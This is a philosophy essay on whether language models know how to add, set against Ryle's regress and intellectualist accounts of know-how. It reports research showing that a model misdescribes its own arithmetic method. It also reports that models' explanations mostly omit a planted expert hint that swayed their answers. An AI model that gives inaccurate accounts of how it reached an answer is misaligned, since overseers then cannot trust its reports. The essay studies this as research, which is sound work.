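# Knowledge-how and knowledge-that in language models

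## Doing a task and saying how it was done

Language models translate, write code and do arithmetic, but their accounts of how they do these things are not always true. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. If the user then asks how it got there, it says that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that researchers who traced the model's computation found two parallel paths instead, one that computes the rough size of the sum and one that computes its last digit.

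Whether a language model knows how to add is a new question, but it bears on an older dispute in philosophy. Knowledge-how is knowing how to do something, such as swim or add. Knowledge-that is knowledge of a fact, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Intellectualism is the view that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. Anti-intellectualism, which philosophers associate with Gilbert Ryle and his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is the view that it is not.

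Cooking is a good way into Ryle's side of it, and The Philosophers' Magazine uses it. People do learn to cook from recipes. But a recipe describes what people who can cook already do, and it doesn't follow that a cook runs through an inner recipe before every stir of the pot. (Ryle also argued that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress, since considering a fact is itself something a person can do well or badly.)

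Most philosophers sided with Ryle for decades. According to *Knowing How* (Stanley and Williamson, 2001), Ryle took knowledge-how to be an ability, made up of dispositions, and knowledge-that to be a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. *Knowing How* argues instead that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. In the simplest version of this intellectualist view, a person knows how to add if there is some way of adding that the person knows is a way to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a toy version, and intellectualists usually want to expand it, but it shows what sort of fact they have in mind.

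A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that many philosophers confused knowing how to do something with being able to do it. This mistake is even easier to make with machines, because their ability is most of what anyone can see. So "skill" here means reliable success at a task across varied cases, whether or not that success amounts to knowledge.

### How a model produces an answer, and then an explanation

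A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Whatever procedure the model uses for addition, for example, comes from this training, not from a rule a programmer wrote, and the finished model comes with no description of it. Anthropic's researchers describe the strategies their models learn as inscrutable.

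Later in training, developers reward the model for good outputs. In mathematics, they can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. This reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't directly train the model to describe its method accurately afterward.

The trained model receives a user's question as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from this input to the next token. During the pass, the network only computes numbers, layer by layer, and writes no text. The new token is then added to the end of the text and the network runs again, so a short answer like 95 may need a single pass, while an explanation of thirty words needs thirty or more.

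Writing out its reasoning before answering, in what is called a chain of thought, helps a model because each written token becomes input for later passes, so the text can work as scratch paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified it confidently. A model that reasoned in writing considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered with the coffee bean.

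There is some direct evidence that writing out the steps can help a model add. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three successive training versions of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, on sums of two, four and six digits, asking sometimes for the answer alone and sometimes for the steps as well. Dalton then blocked the model's access to particular statements in its written working and measured how much the later text changed. In the final version, blocking a statement about a carry changed the later text more than blocking a comparable random statement. Dalton also passed the written working from one version to another, and all three versions were more accurate with the final version's working than with working from the earlier two. When a model carries the 1 in its written working, then, the carrying can be part of how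 it gets the answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote about carrying the 1 after it already had the answer.

A chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the process that produced the answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal traces of the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. Claude also reported a calculation for the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign that it had done one.

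An explanation requested afterwards differs from both of these because the pass that produced 95 is over. The model receives the whole conversation, including its own answer, and runs new passes to produce the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this second computation accesses whatever drove the first. The model could build a plausible story from the question and answer alone, as a bystander would have to.

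The two computations are separate, but the later one can still draw on the earlier one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, illustrates this with the phrase "Time flies". Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each layer that uses it, the model keeps two lists of numbers for every token so far, a key and a value. If the next token is "fast", the network computes a third list for it, a query, and the match between that query and each stored key determines how much of the corresponding value enters the new computation. Some of what the network computed while producing 95 is therefore still available when it starts on the explanation, though whether the explanation uses it is an open question.

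Eftekharizadeh tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers, using an influence that the experimenter controlled. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small models, that sentence raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models why they had chosen it. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 percent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4 percent did. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, but a wider search through all 8,464 of them found only eight mentions of the expert that the first count had missed.

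The transcripts can't rule out that the explanations drew on the real cause, and Eftekharizadeh doesn't claim that they do. The second computation might use the expert's opinion without naming it, and the transcript would look the same. Interventions inside the models didn't settle the question either. In the three main models, no result survived its controls, and the one result that did, in the fourth model, had other possible explanations.

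Anthropic guesses that Claude explains arithmetic this way because it learned to simulate explanations that people wrote, and people write about carrying the 1. It had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" directly, with no such text to copy. If that is right, Claude learned to do sums and to explain them separately, and it would be somewhat lucky if the explanation matched the method.

### Four things that can come apart

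Much of the confusion about cases like this comes from running together four things:

1. having the skill;
2. giving a correct task description, which states some way in which the task can be done, whoever does it;
3. giving a correct self-description, which states the way in which the model did the task itself;
4. knowing that one has the skill.

Suppose a shopkeeper adds 36 and 59 in her head by adding 60 to 36 and taking 1 away, then tells a customer that she carried the 1. She can add, and the method she described works, but she is wrong about what she herself did. If the customer had first asked whether she could do the sum, she would have correctly said yes.

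Claude 3.5 Haiku is in much the same position. A single right answer would not show skill, since a model might have memorised it. Anthropic's researchers considered whether Claude had stored enormous addition tables, but found that it computed the answer. The model said that it added 36 and 59 by adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This reply correctly describes how to do the task, and a child could learn from it, but on Anthropic's evidence it is false as a description of what the model did.

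Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Dalton, looking for proof that language models contain textbook algorithms, calls the results from the same line of research suggestive but not definitive. Dalton also found that a simple statistical readout could recover the carries from the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B, although changing that activity did not reliably change the answer in the way a different carry should. Claude may therefore also have something like a carry in the part of its computation that nobody has traced. Even so, the model's reply describes working through the ones and then the tens, while the traced computation has two paths running side by side. The self-description is very probably wrong, at least for this model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may add differently.

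Someone can also have a description of a task without the skill to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learner who watches a swimmer while an instructor says, truthfully, that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner now knows a true fact about how to swim but may still be unable to swim.

The trouble with self-description extends beyond arithmetic, but it is not total. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's description of the process behind its own "creative" writing was not a valid example of introspection. In their other example, a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, and they accept this as a minimal kind of introspection. However, inferring a setting falls short of describing the method used to do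 a task.

Models are somewhat better at knowing whether they can do a task than at knowing how they do it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models showed some ability to estimate their own knowledge and predict their own behaviour, though it also warns that models may make up claims about their mental states. Anthropic found part of a mechanism for something similar in Claude. A circuit (a set of connected internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation) makes Claude decline to answer by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses that circuit. Sometimes a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though Claude has no facts about the person, and Claude invents an answer. These findings concern knowledge of facts, so they bear on skills only by analogy. Still, a model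 could know that it can add and be wrong about how it does so.

The simple intellectualist formula says that knowing how to add only requires knowing, of some method, that it is a way to add. The school method is a way to add, and this remains true even if a model like Claude falsely says "I carried the 1" when describing how it added. People argue that knowing how to add can't consist in knowing facts because a model can add while holding false propositions about its own procedure, but the formula doesn't require the model to describe its own procedure correctly. Whether a model holds a proposition just because it writes the sentence is a further question.

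That doesn't prove the intellectualist right. Claude adds by a different method from the one it can state, and it would be odd if its skill consisted in knowing a fact about the stated method. Whether this refutes intellectualism depends on what "knows how" requires, and rival accounts differ on that.

One question is whether skill without accurate self-description is knowledge or only reliable success. The other is what follows for elicitation, which covers any method of getting a model to show or state what it can do or what it has learned. Someone who only wants sums done needs just the skill. Someone who wants to learn to add needs a task description, and Claude's is good enough for that. An auditor who wants to know how this particular model reached this particular answer needs a self-description, and will have to find out whether asking the model can provide one.

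## Ryle's regress argument applied to neural networks

If Claude's skill at addition consisted in knowing facts about addition, something would still have to apply those facts to add 36 and 59. Ryle (1946) thought this problem refuted intellectualism. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or he sees it and can't apply it. Further maxims about how to apply maxims wouldn't help, since he could be just as stupid about applying those.

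Philosophers disagree about how to state Ryle's regress argument precisely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four versions. Nearly everyone who worked on them was writing about people. A few discussed computers, but none of them claimed that the premises apply to a forward pass or a prompt.

### Considering a fact before acting

One version takes Ryle's talk of "considering" propositions literally. It needs three premises:

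1. Anyone who does something employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, one has to contemplate it.

Suppose a woman adds two numbers. She employs her knowledge of how to add (premise 1), this is knowledge of a proposition (premise 2), and she contemplates that proposition (premise 3). But contemplating is also something she does, so she employs her knowledge of how to contemplate. That is knowledge of another proposition, which she must contemplate too, and so on, so she never gets to the sum. Since people do add, at least one premise is false. Ryle's followers reject intellectualism, which is premise 2.

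In 1975, Carl Ginet instead rejected premise 3. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, quotes Ginet's example of leaving a room. Ginet knows that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing, and he acts on this knowledge "quite automatically", without formulating the proposition in his mind or out loud.

Stanley and Williamson challenge premise 1, which they think is plausible only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Likewise, a driver who brakes at a red light need not intentionally contemplate the fact that the light is red. If the contemplation isn't intentional, it requires no know-how and the regress stops. Alva Noë objected that the contemplation might be intentional but unconscious. Yuri Cath replied that there is no clear reason to think this happens every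 time people use what they know.

Ginet replied that people can act on knowledge without contemplating it first, and this alone seems to be enough to answer Ryle's regress argument. Some scholars even think this point is all Ryle wanted to establish.

Premise 3 looks even less plausible for a forward pass. When Claude produces 95, the pass contains no sentence about carrying for Claude to contemplate. If the model knows any facts about addition, it uses them without stating them. Writing out a rule takes forward passes too, so a model that had to write one out before every pass could never start.

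The model consults no rule when it adds, but its skill could still be knowledge-that if premise 3 is false. If Ginet can use a fact he knows about a door without reciting it, the fact that the network recites no rule doesn't count against intellectualism.

### Using a fact without considering it

The key premise of the employment version, which Cath formulated, is that anyone who employs knowledge of a fact also employs a separate piece of knowledge, which is how to employ the first. If all knowledge-how is knowledge-that, this separate piece is knowledge of another fact. Employing that knowledge requires employing knowledge of a third fact, and so on. Ginet's door example doesn't stop this regress, because the premise allows him to use what he knows without thinking about it.

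Intellectualists can answer that putting a known fact to use is more like a reflex than an action. They also deny that knowledge-that is inert until someone applies it. Stanley adds that if using knowledge-that requires further know-how, then using know-how should too, so Ryle faces the same regress.

In *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), Brian Weatherson answers that skills are dispositions and dispositions stop regresses. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, nothing has to come between the blow and the note. Knowing a fact might be a disposition too, and Weatherson grants that this could stop the regress in theory. But he thinks that in practice people face so many possible considerations that they need skill to apply the right ones.

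Suppose training has arranged Claude's weights so that 6 plus 9 yields a final digit of 5. The same arrangement both stores this fact and uses it, and no part of the network looks the fact up and then determines how to use it. The employment premise requires two distinct states, and here there seems to be only one.

An intellectualist can call the arrangement knowledge that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and a Rylean can call it a disposition to write 5. Neither has to add anything that puts it to use, so both avoid the regress. Stanley is right that, at least for a network, this version of the argument defeats both views or neither.

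### Picking the right fact and using it well

Weatherson's own version of the regress is about intelligence. Suppose that a person must trigger a representation of relevant knowledge before acting intelligently, and that triggering the right one is itself an intelligent action. Then no intelligent action could begin. But some actions, such as good chess moves, are plainly intelligent.

Stanley avoids the regress by claiming that triggering a representation is automatic, so it can go well or badly but can't be done intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson rightly finds this hard to believe. Forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic, and it's also stupid. Weatherson also imagines Suzy, who wonders whether a party will be a success and remembers that Jack, who usually spoils parties, is away. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to stop and consider an alien invasion.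 Weatherson concludes that intelligent action doesn't always require triggering a representation first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia offers intellectualists another reply. An action can manifest knowledge because the knowledge guides it, or merely because the action is evidence of the knowledge, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. The regress arises only if the knowledge has to guide the action. This reply blocks the argument, but it's a little disappointing, since evidence that someone knows how to do something doesn't explain how she does it well.

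Small thinks Ryle wanted this explanation all along. On this reading, Ryle was mainly asking what makes an action intelligent, not whether know-how is propositional. A woman may know that she can open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door or ordering a subordinate to open it. Knowing that each way works doesn't explain why she sensibly chose the knob, or why she turned it gently instead of ripping it off. Stanley leaves the choice and its execution to automatic mechanisms, and Small objects that this avoids the regress by giving up on the explanation.

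A bare disposition wouldn't satisfy Ryle either. A well-regulated clock keeps good time, he pointed out, and nobody calls it intelligent. A skilled person is ready to correct lapses and to cope with varied situations. (Ryle's line between skill and automatic habit may be less sharp than he thought. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, argues that he confuses doing something successfully without paying attention with the kind of automatic behaviour that explains why a performance misfires.)

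A language model both chooses and executes within the forward pass. Nothing has to trigger the relevant knowledge beforehand, so the premise that Weatherson rejects is false of the model too.

Whether the model's selection counts as intelligent is harder to say. Weatherson takes intelligence to be "the good operation of the cognitive system", and by that definition a network that picks out the right digits might well qualify. On Ryle's standard, it depends on whether the model catches its mistakes and copes with unfamiliar cases, and one correct sum gives almost no evidence about either.

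Weatherson argues that nobody finds a witty reply by surveying every possible reply, even unconsciously, because there are infinitely many. Some of the skill must therefore lie in which replies come to mind. Unlike a person, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary at each pass, so it doesn't need a shortlist of next tokens. But it can't score every possible reply, and its scores are only good if the pass has already picked out what matters in the text.

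*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) applies Ryle's positive view to language models. It treats intellectual powers as capacities for complex rule-governed performance that don't require innate hidden rules, and concludes that language models have these powers. It also raises the worry that a model may be like a child reciting the multiplication table. Ryle's example of the clock strengthens this worry, because a clock can conform to a rule perfectly without any intelligence.

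### The pupil who accepts every rule

Ryle borrowed his remaining version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher gives him an extra proposition, that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it but still can't see that the conclusion follows. So the teacher adds another, that the conclusion is true if the premises and the first extra proposition are true. The pupil accepts that as well, and this can go on forever. Ryle concludes that "knowing a rule is knowing how", not having one more piece of information.

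Stanley replies that a pupil who never draws the conclusion doesn't understand the premises, because anyone who grasps the word "if" is disposed to draw it. This reply depends on a disputed theory of meaning, whose critics include Stanley's co-author Timothy Williamson. Intellectualists can also say that the pupil can't see that the rule covers this case, or that he lacks a practical mode of presentation of the rule, meaning a way of thinking about it that guides action.

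Ryle anticipated the related reply that good reasoners know the logicians' formulas "implicitly". He called it a shuffle, because someone could have that implicit knowledge and still be a fool in applying it. The issue remains unsettled. Besson (2010), in *Propositions, Dispositions and Logical Knowledge*, defends the view that knowing a logical rule is propositional knowledge, against philosophers who use Carroll's puzzle to argue that it is a disposition.

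Carroll's story shows that adding premises can't take the place of drawing the conclusion. But intellectualists need only hold that being able to draw the conclusion is part of knowing a proposition, and the story doesn't rule that out.

### A written rule for carrying

A forward pass contains no list of premises for a teacher to extend, but a prompt can contain one. Suppose a user asks a weak model for the sum of 36 and 59 and supplies a rule:

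1. If the ones add up to 10 or more, write the last digit of the total and carry 1 to the tens.

The model writes that 6 plus 9 is 15, puts down the 5, forgets the carry and answers 85. So the user adds more rules:

2. Because 15 is more than 10, rule 1 applies here, so carry the 1.
3. When a rule applies, do what it says.
4. Rule 3 is also a rule, so when it applies, do what it says.

The model repeats each of these back and answers 85 every time.

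Rule 2 was worth trying because it identifies the case for the model. An instruction to work out 3 plus 5 plus 1 would be better, because it replaces carrying with an easier task. Rules 3 and 4 can't help, because they add nothing about addition and a model that can't act on rule 2 is no more likely to be able to act on rule 3. At some point the text has to end in something like "3 + 5 + 1 =" and the model has to write 9 without a further instruction. A strong model may reach this point with no rules and a weak one may need every digit spelled out, but every model must eventually act without further instruction. This also applies when the model writes the rules itself in a chain of thought, because every token of the rules still comes from a forward pass.

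In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment much like this one, but to find out whether models learn general rules or rely on similar examples. They put a short program for digit-by-digit addition in the prompt and trained models to recite the relevant line at each step and carry it out. After training this way on sums of up to five digits, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, got 91.1 percent of nine-digit sums right. Training on the worked steps without the program gave less than 40 percent accuracy on similar sums.

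Ryle never denied that written rules can help a great deal. He called them "banisters for toddlers", useful to people who are still learning.

The models always selected the right rule, but they still sometimes botched a basic operation such as "pop", which removes the last item from a list. In one example, the model removed two numbers instead of one. This case fits Small's distinction between choosing a method and executing it. An extra rule could explain that popping means copying every item except the last, but then the model would have to copy correctly. Llama-2-7B is very weak by current standards, and a 2026 model would probably not make this mistake, but it would still have to perform some operation that its instructions don't explain.

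### Fodor's primitive operations

Jerry Fodor thought psychologists could explain behaviour by instructions even though the instructions eventually break down into primitive operations, which the system performs without needing to know how. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, Fodor (1968) imagines a little man in the head who ties a person's shoes by following instructions. The obvious objection is that someone would then have to explain how the little man does it. Fodor replies that the instructions provide the explanation, and that the little man only stands in for mechanisms psychologists can't yet describe. Stich and Nichols call the paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the agent can't consciously access.

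Fodor also saw that the regress would return if speaking Latin well took separate instructions, because following those instructions well would take still more. So the little man has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. Similarly, a user who adds "and do it correctly" to the carrying rule hasn't given the model another step to perform.

Fodor later developed the comparison with computers in *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to Tanney's *Ryle's Regress and Cognitive Science* (2009), explicit rules stop at the first level in this comparison, and the rules for applying them reduce to causal processes built into the machine. Any explanation of a calculating device needs something that stops the regress of rules. In an example from LibreTexts' *Architectures against Homunculi*, explaining one step of an algorithm by breaking it into four smaller steps leaves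 four steps to explain.

The multiplications inside a network don't by themselves explain how it applies a rule such as "carry the 1", since the network also multiplies by weights when it translates French. The multiplications seem like good candidates for primitive operations, because the hardware performs them and nobody thinks it needs to know how. But the rule doesn't break down into instructions to multiply by particular weights. Nobody wrote such instructions, and the model doesn't read any.

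A better candidate is a step that the model completes in one forward pass, such as writing 9 after "3 + 5 + 1 =". The written rule breaks down into steps like this, which the model performs without further instructions.

A model learns these steps in training, however, whereas a computer's basic operations are built in. Training can leave some steps out. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on worked column addition but withheld a block of sums. The model could then add 42 and 43, which needs no carry, but failed on 47 plus 48, because no training example had shown it 4 plus 4 plus 1 in the tens column. Single-pass steps also have parts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in what looks from outside like one step, it used two parallel paths.

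Fodor's reply may still succeed, because it requires only operations that the system can perform without instructions, and these may be learned, unreliable and internally complex. Carlotta Pavese's version of intellectualism has a similar structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she models a practical grasp of a task on a computer program, which breaks the task into the smallest parts that the system can execute. Steps performed in a single pass would also count as such parts.

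Tanney thinks that reducing the rules to causal processes doesn't halt the regress, but instead shows that intelligent activity is unlike what computers do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she adds that once a supposedly rational process has become mechanical, we should wonder whether it is still thinking.

Even if this objection is correct, the model still applies the carrying rule through a causal process, but applying it may not be an exercise of intelligence. Fodor's reply can't remove that doubt by itself, since a clock also works without an endless series of instructions. But human skill depends on causal processes in neurons, so the presence of causal processes in a network can't be enough to rule out intelligence. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that the evidence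 rules out Fodor's 1975 theory as an account of the brain. If so, people don't apply rules in quite the way Fodor's computer does either.

### How far the regress reaches

Weatherson thinks that considerations like these count against the claim that an intellectual skill is a piece of knowledge. He describes Bob, who knows that a certain transformation often helps with a certain kind of mathematical puzzle. Bob would say so at once if asked, but the transformation never occurs to him while he is working on such a puzzle, so he has the knowledge without the skill. The weak model that recites the carrying rule and answers 85 is in a similar position, if reciting the rule is enough for knowing it.

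The regress doesn't refute the weaker claim that knowledge always constitutes or causes skill. Against this claim, Weatherson offers the case of Ross, an economics student who picks the right model for an exam question but believes that it works only because people are perfectly rational. Weatherson thinks that Ross has skill without knowing that the model is relevant, but admits that the case isn't conclusive.

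A language model's skill at addition can't consist entirely of rules that it reads or writes, because a forward pass has to apply them. The weights might still contain knowledge-that in some unwritten form. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, a notion philosophers have applied to networks without explicit rules. The regress can't rule this out, because Ginet's reply, that someone can use their knowledge of how a door opens without putting it into words, can also be made for facts stored in weights.

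The regress also gives no reason to expect a model's description of its own method to be false. A model could add two numbers without consulting a sentence about how to add, then describe correctly what it did. But even completely accurate written working would leave out part of the method, because the model produces each line by steps it doesn't write down.

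## What rival accounts say of a skilled model that misdescribes itself

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly, then incorrectly describes how it did so. Philosophers who accept both facts could still disagree about whether it knows how to add, because they disagree about what "knows how" requires. Most of them were writing about people, so applying their accounts to Claude takes some extrapolation.

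### The intellectualist condition

Intellectualists often start from grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" looks a lot like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing an answer to a question. So knowing how to play the piano should be knowing an answer to the question "How could I play the piano?" One answer is enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Mary can know how to make pasta even if she knows only one recipe. Many intellectualists also add a clause about how the person thinks of the method, which gives this condition:

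*S knows how to do a task if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way S could do the task, and S thinks of w under a practical mode of presentation.*

Critics dispute the grammatical argument. Russian, for example, has a verb that means knowing how to do something but never takes a question after it. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, defends the argument but thinks the best case for intellectualism isn't linguistic.

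The condition concerns what S herself could do. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains this part of Jason Stanley's view with the example of Karl, who knows how to curl his tongue. Karl has to know that some way of curling it is a way for him to do it, not just that other people can do it that way.

The school method is a way to add, and it is probably a way Claude could add if it writes out the columns, since Dalton found that written carries can help a model reach its answer. Claude might therefore know how to add by the school method even though it used another method to get 95. But this knowledge wouldn't explain how it got 95, just as knowing long division doesn't explain how someone gets an answer from a calculator. Intellectualists who want know-how to explain performance must hold that Claude knows something about the method it used.

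### Why the mode of presentation matters

Intellectualists need the last clause because of cases like the learner at the pool. Once she believes her instructor, she knows, of the swimmer's way of swimming, that she could swim that way too, but she might still drown if she jumped in.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of a thing. Pavese's *Practical Representation* gives the example of a person who sees a table in front of her and a person who only hears that there is one. They know the same fact in different ways. Similarly, the learner and the swimmer may know the same fact about the same strokes, but only the swimmer thinks of them in a way that guides her own movements.

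Stanley tried to do without this clause. He pointed out that "could" is ambiguous. The instructor may mean that the learner could swim this way after training, but the learner needs to know that she could do it in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick's example of Mary is a problem for this reply. Mary is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown.

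So the clause is hard to avoid, but it's also rather obscure. John Koethe worried that it assumes what intellectualists want to explain. If thinking of swimming "practically" just means thinking of it the way someone who knows how to swim does, the clause is circular.

Pavese answers Koethe by appealing to computer programs. *Practical Senses* builds on Gottlob Frege's idea that an expression has a sense, which determines what the expression refers to. A program similarly determines an output. Pavese finds examples of practical senses in operational semantics, which defines a program's meaning by the steps a machine takes to run it.

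Suppose a machine can add but has no operation for multiplying. It can't execute "multiply the number by 2", but it can execute "add the number to itself", which gives the same result. For this machine, only the instruction to add represents doubling practically, because it breaks the task into operations the machine can perform. A system that represents a task this way can therefore do the task.

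This mostly answers Koethe, because the clause now mentions only the ability to perform basic operations, and a system can have that ability without knowing how to do anything. But a pocket calculator also breaks addition into operations it can execute, and hardly anyone thinks it knows a fact about addition, so satisfying the practical clause isn't enough for knowledge.

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) is more generous to programs, treating an algorithm as Ryle's knowing how, written down and executed by the machine that reads it. It also discusses an objection from the computer scientist Allen Newell, who held that a data structure only represents knowledge, and that the knowledge belongs to the agent whose behaviour it explains. It replies that code does something when it runs. That's true, but so does Ryle's clock, so doing something isn't enough for knowing how.

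Claude's two paths look like a practical representation in Pavese's sense, since the network can carry out both. Pavese also allows for practical representations that involve no concepts, such as those that control bodily movement, so it may not matter whether Claude has a concept of either path. What nobody has shown is that Claude knows that this method is a way to add. (Whether the paths would count as tacit knowledge on Martin Davies's stricter definition is a separate question.)

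### Catching a ball

People also misdescribe their own methods without seeming to lose their know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson's example of people catching a ball. The catchers' eyes jump ahead of the ball one or more times as it flies towards them, but they believe they watch it the whole time.

Psychologists found that people make a similar mistake about how they decide which way to run to catch a ball. When a ball comes straight at them, people adjust their speed so that their gaze keeps tilting upwards, but more and more slowly. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought they were better than average at ball games to imagine a ball thrown from 20 metres away and to say how they would know where to go. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze. He tried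 to work out the answer from first principles and was wrong about how people use the angle.

Some of the others said they went by the highest point of the ball's flight. This can't be right, because fielders start running in the correct direction before the ball gets there. In another experiment, people caught a ball and then immediately chose the description that best matched how their gaze had moved. Some confidently chose descriptions that would have guaranteed a miss.

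The players know how to catch. But if knowing a fact requires believing it, and they don't believe that their eyes jump ahead of the ball, then they don't know that this is a way for them to catch. This looks like knowledge-how without the knowledge-that intellectualists require. The same argument applies to Claude, which adds by two paths but describes adding column by column.

Intellectualists can reply that someone with a false belief about their method may also have a true one. A player might believe that he watches the ball throughout and also believe, in some sense, that what he actually does is a way to catch it. Robert Stalnaker's account of belief explains how this is possible. Roughly, someone believes a proposition if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if it and their other beliefs were true. Suppose Athena intentionally catches the ball by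 a certain method in game after game. She is disposed to do what the method involves, and doing so gets her what she wants, so she believes that the method is a way for her to catch the ball, even if she can't say so.

Claude is disposed to use its two paths, and they give the right answer, but it isn't clear what plays the part of Athena's desire. Perhaps training gave Claude something like the goal of answering correctly. If so, intellectualists could use Stalnaker's account to say that Claude believes its method works. But the more readily dispositions count as beliefs, the less intellectualism differs from Ryle's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia draws a similar lesson from Stalnaker, that intellectualism about know-how may work best as anti-intellectualism about belief and knowledge.

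There are ways to avoid choosing between "Claude believes it" and "Claude doesn't". Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they weren't. He calls these "in-between" cases, where it's not quite right to say that the person has the belief or that they lack it. Intellectualists could also stop requiring belief for knowledge. *Knowing Without Believing* (2011) argues that people sometimes know a fact without determinately believing it, though it sets aside knowing how, which it says may be different.

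Claude can be compared with the players because it could have written, in ordinary English, "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately." Reed and colleagues chose catching because people can, in principle, report whether their gaze is going up or down. They also discuss an objection from David Shanks and Mark St. John, who argued that if a speaker's grammar is stored in connection weights, the speaker's failure to report it doesn't show implicit knowledge. A version of that objection would apply to Claude if the comparison required it to report its own weights, which nobody expects of a network, but Claude's case is more like catching.

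### Whether knowledge has to go into words

Some opponents of intellectualism argue that knowledge-that must be something a person can put into words, at least in principle. Because skilled people often can't explain what they do, these opponents conclude that their know-how can't be knowledge-that. They often cite psychologists' distinction between declarative memory, which stores facts people can state, and procedural memory, which allowed the amnesic patient H.M. to improve at a motor task.

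Fodor and Stalnaker thought this demand confuses knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain it. This seems right, because a good explanation takes vocabulary, and often theory, that the task doesn't need.

Stanley adds that people can always put their know-how into words, if only by using a word like "this". A punch-drunk boxer who can't describe his technique can still act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw" (a left-handed boxer). Plenty of ordinary factual knowledge also depends on pointing, such as knowing that this is the tool for the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a person may use only part of a method on any one occasion, so "this" may not refer to all of it.

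Pointing works even less well for Claude. An onlooker can see how the boxer moves, but if Claude adds another pair of numbers and says "This is how I add", the user sees only the total. Claude could do better by pointing to a chain of thought, if it was faithful.

Two less common accounts make explaining central to know-how, and Claude does surprisingly well on both. Edward Craig suggests that knowing how to do something is being able to teach others to do it. Joshua Habgood-Coote holds that it is the ability to produce right answers to the question of how to do it. Claude's explanation of how to add by carrying is a good lesson and a right answer to "How does one add?", even though Claude itself doesn't add that way. Both accounts seem to use the wrong test, though, since a brilliant swimmer who can't teach would do worse on them than Claude.

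### Ability without knowledge-how

On the simplest ability view, Claude knows how to add because it adds reliably, and its explanation of how it adds is irrelevant. Few philosophers now accept this view, partly because of a case from Katherine Hawley. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. She unconsciously taps her cigarette pack whenever she smokes. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the tapping. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries, so she has the ability, but she doesn't seem to know how to annoy him.

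Like Susie, Claude succeeds by one method and names another, but Claude is wrong only about which method it used. The method it names, carrying the 1, does give the sum of 36 and 59. Susie is also wrong about what works. Smoking doesn't annoy Joe, so she would fail to annoy him if she smoked without the pack.

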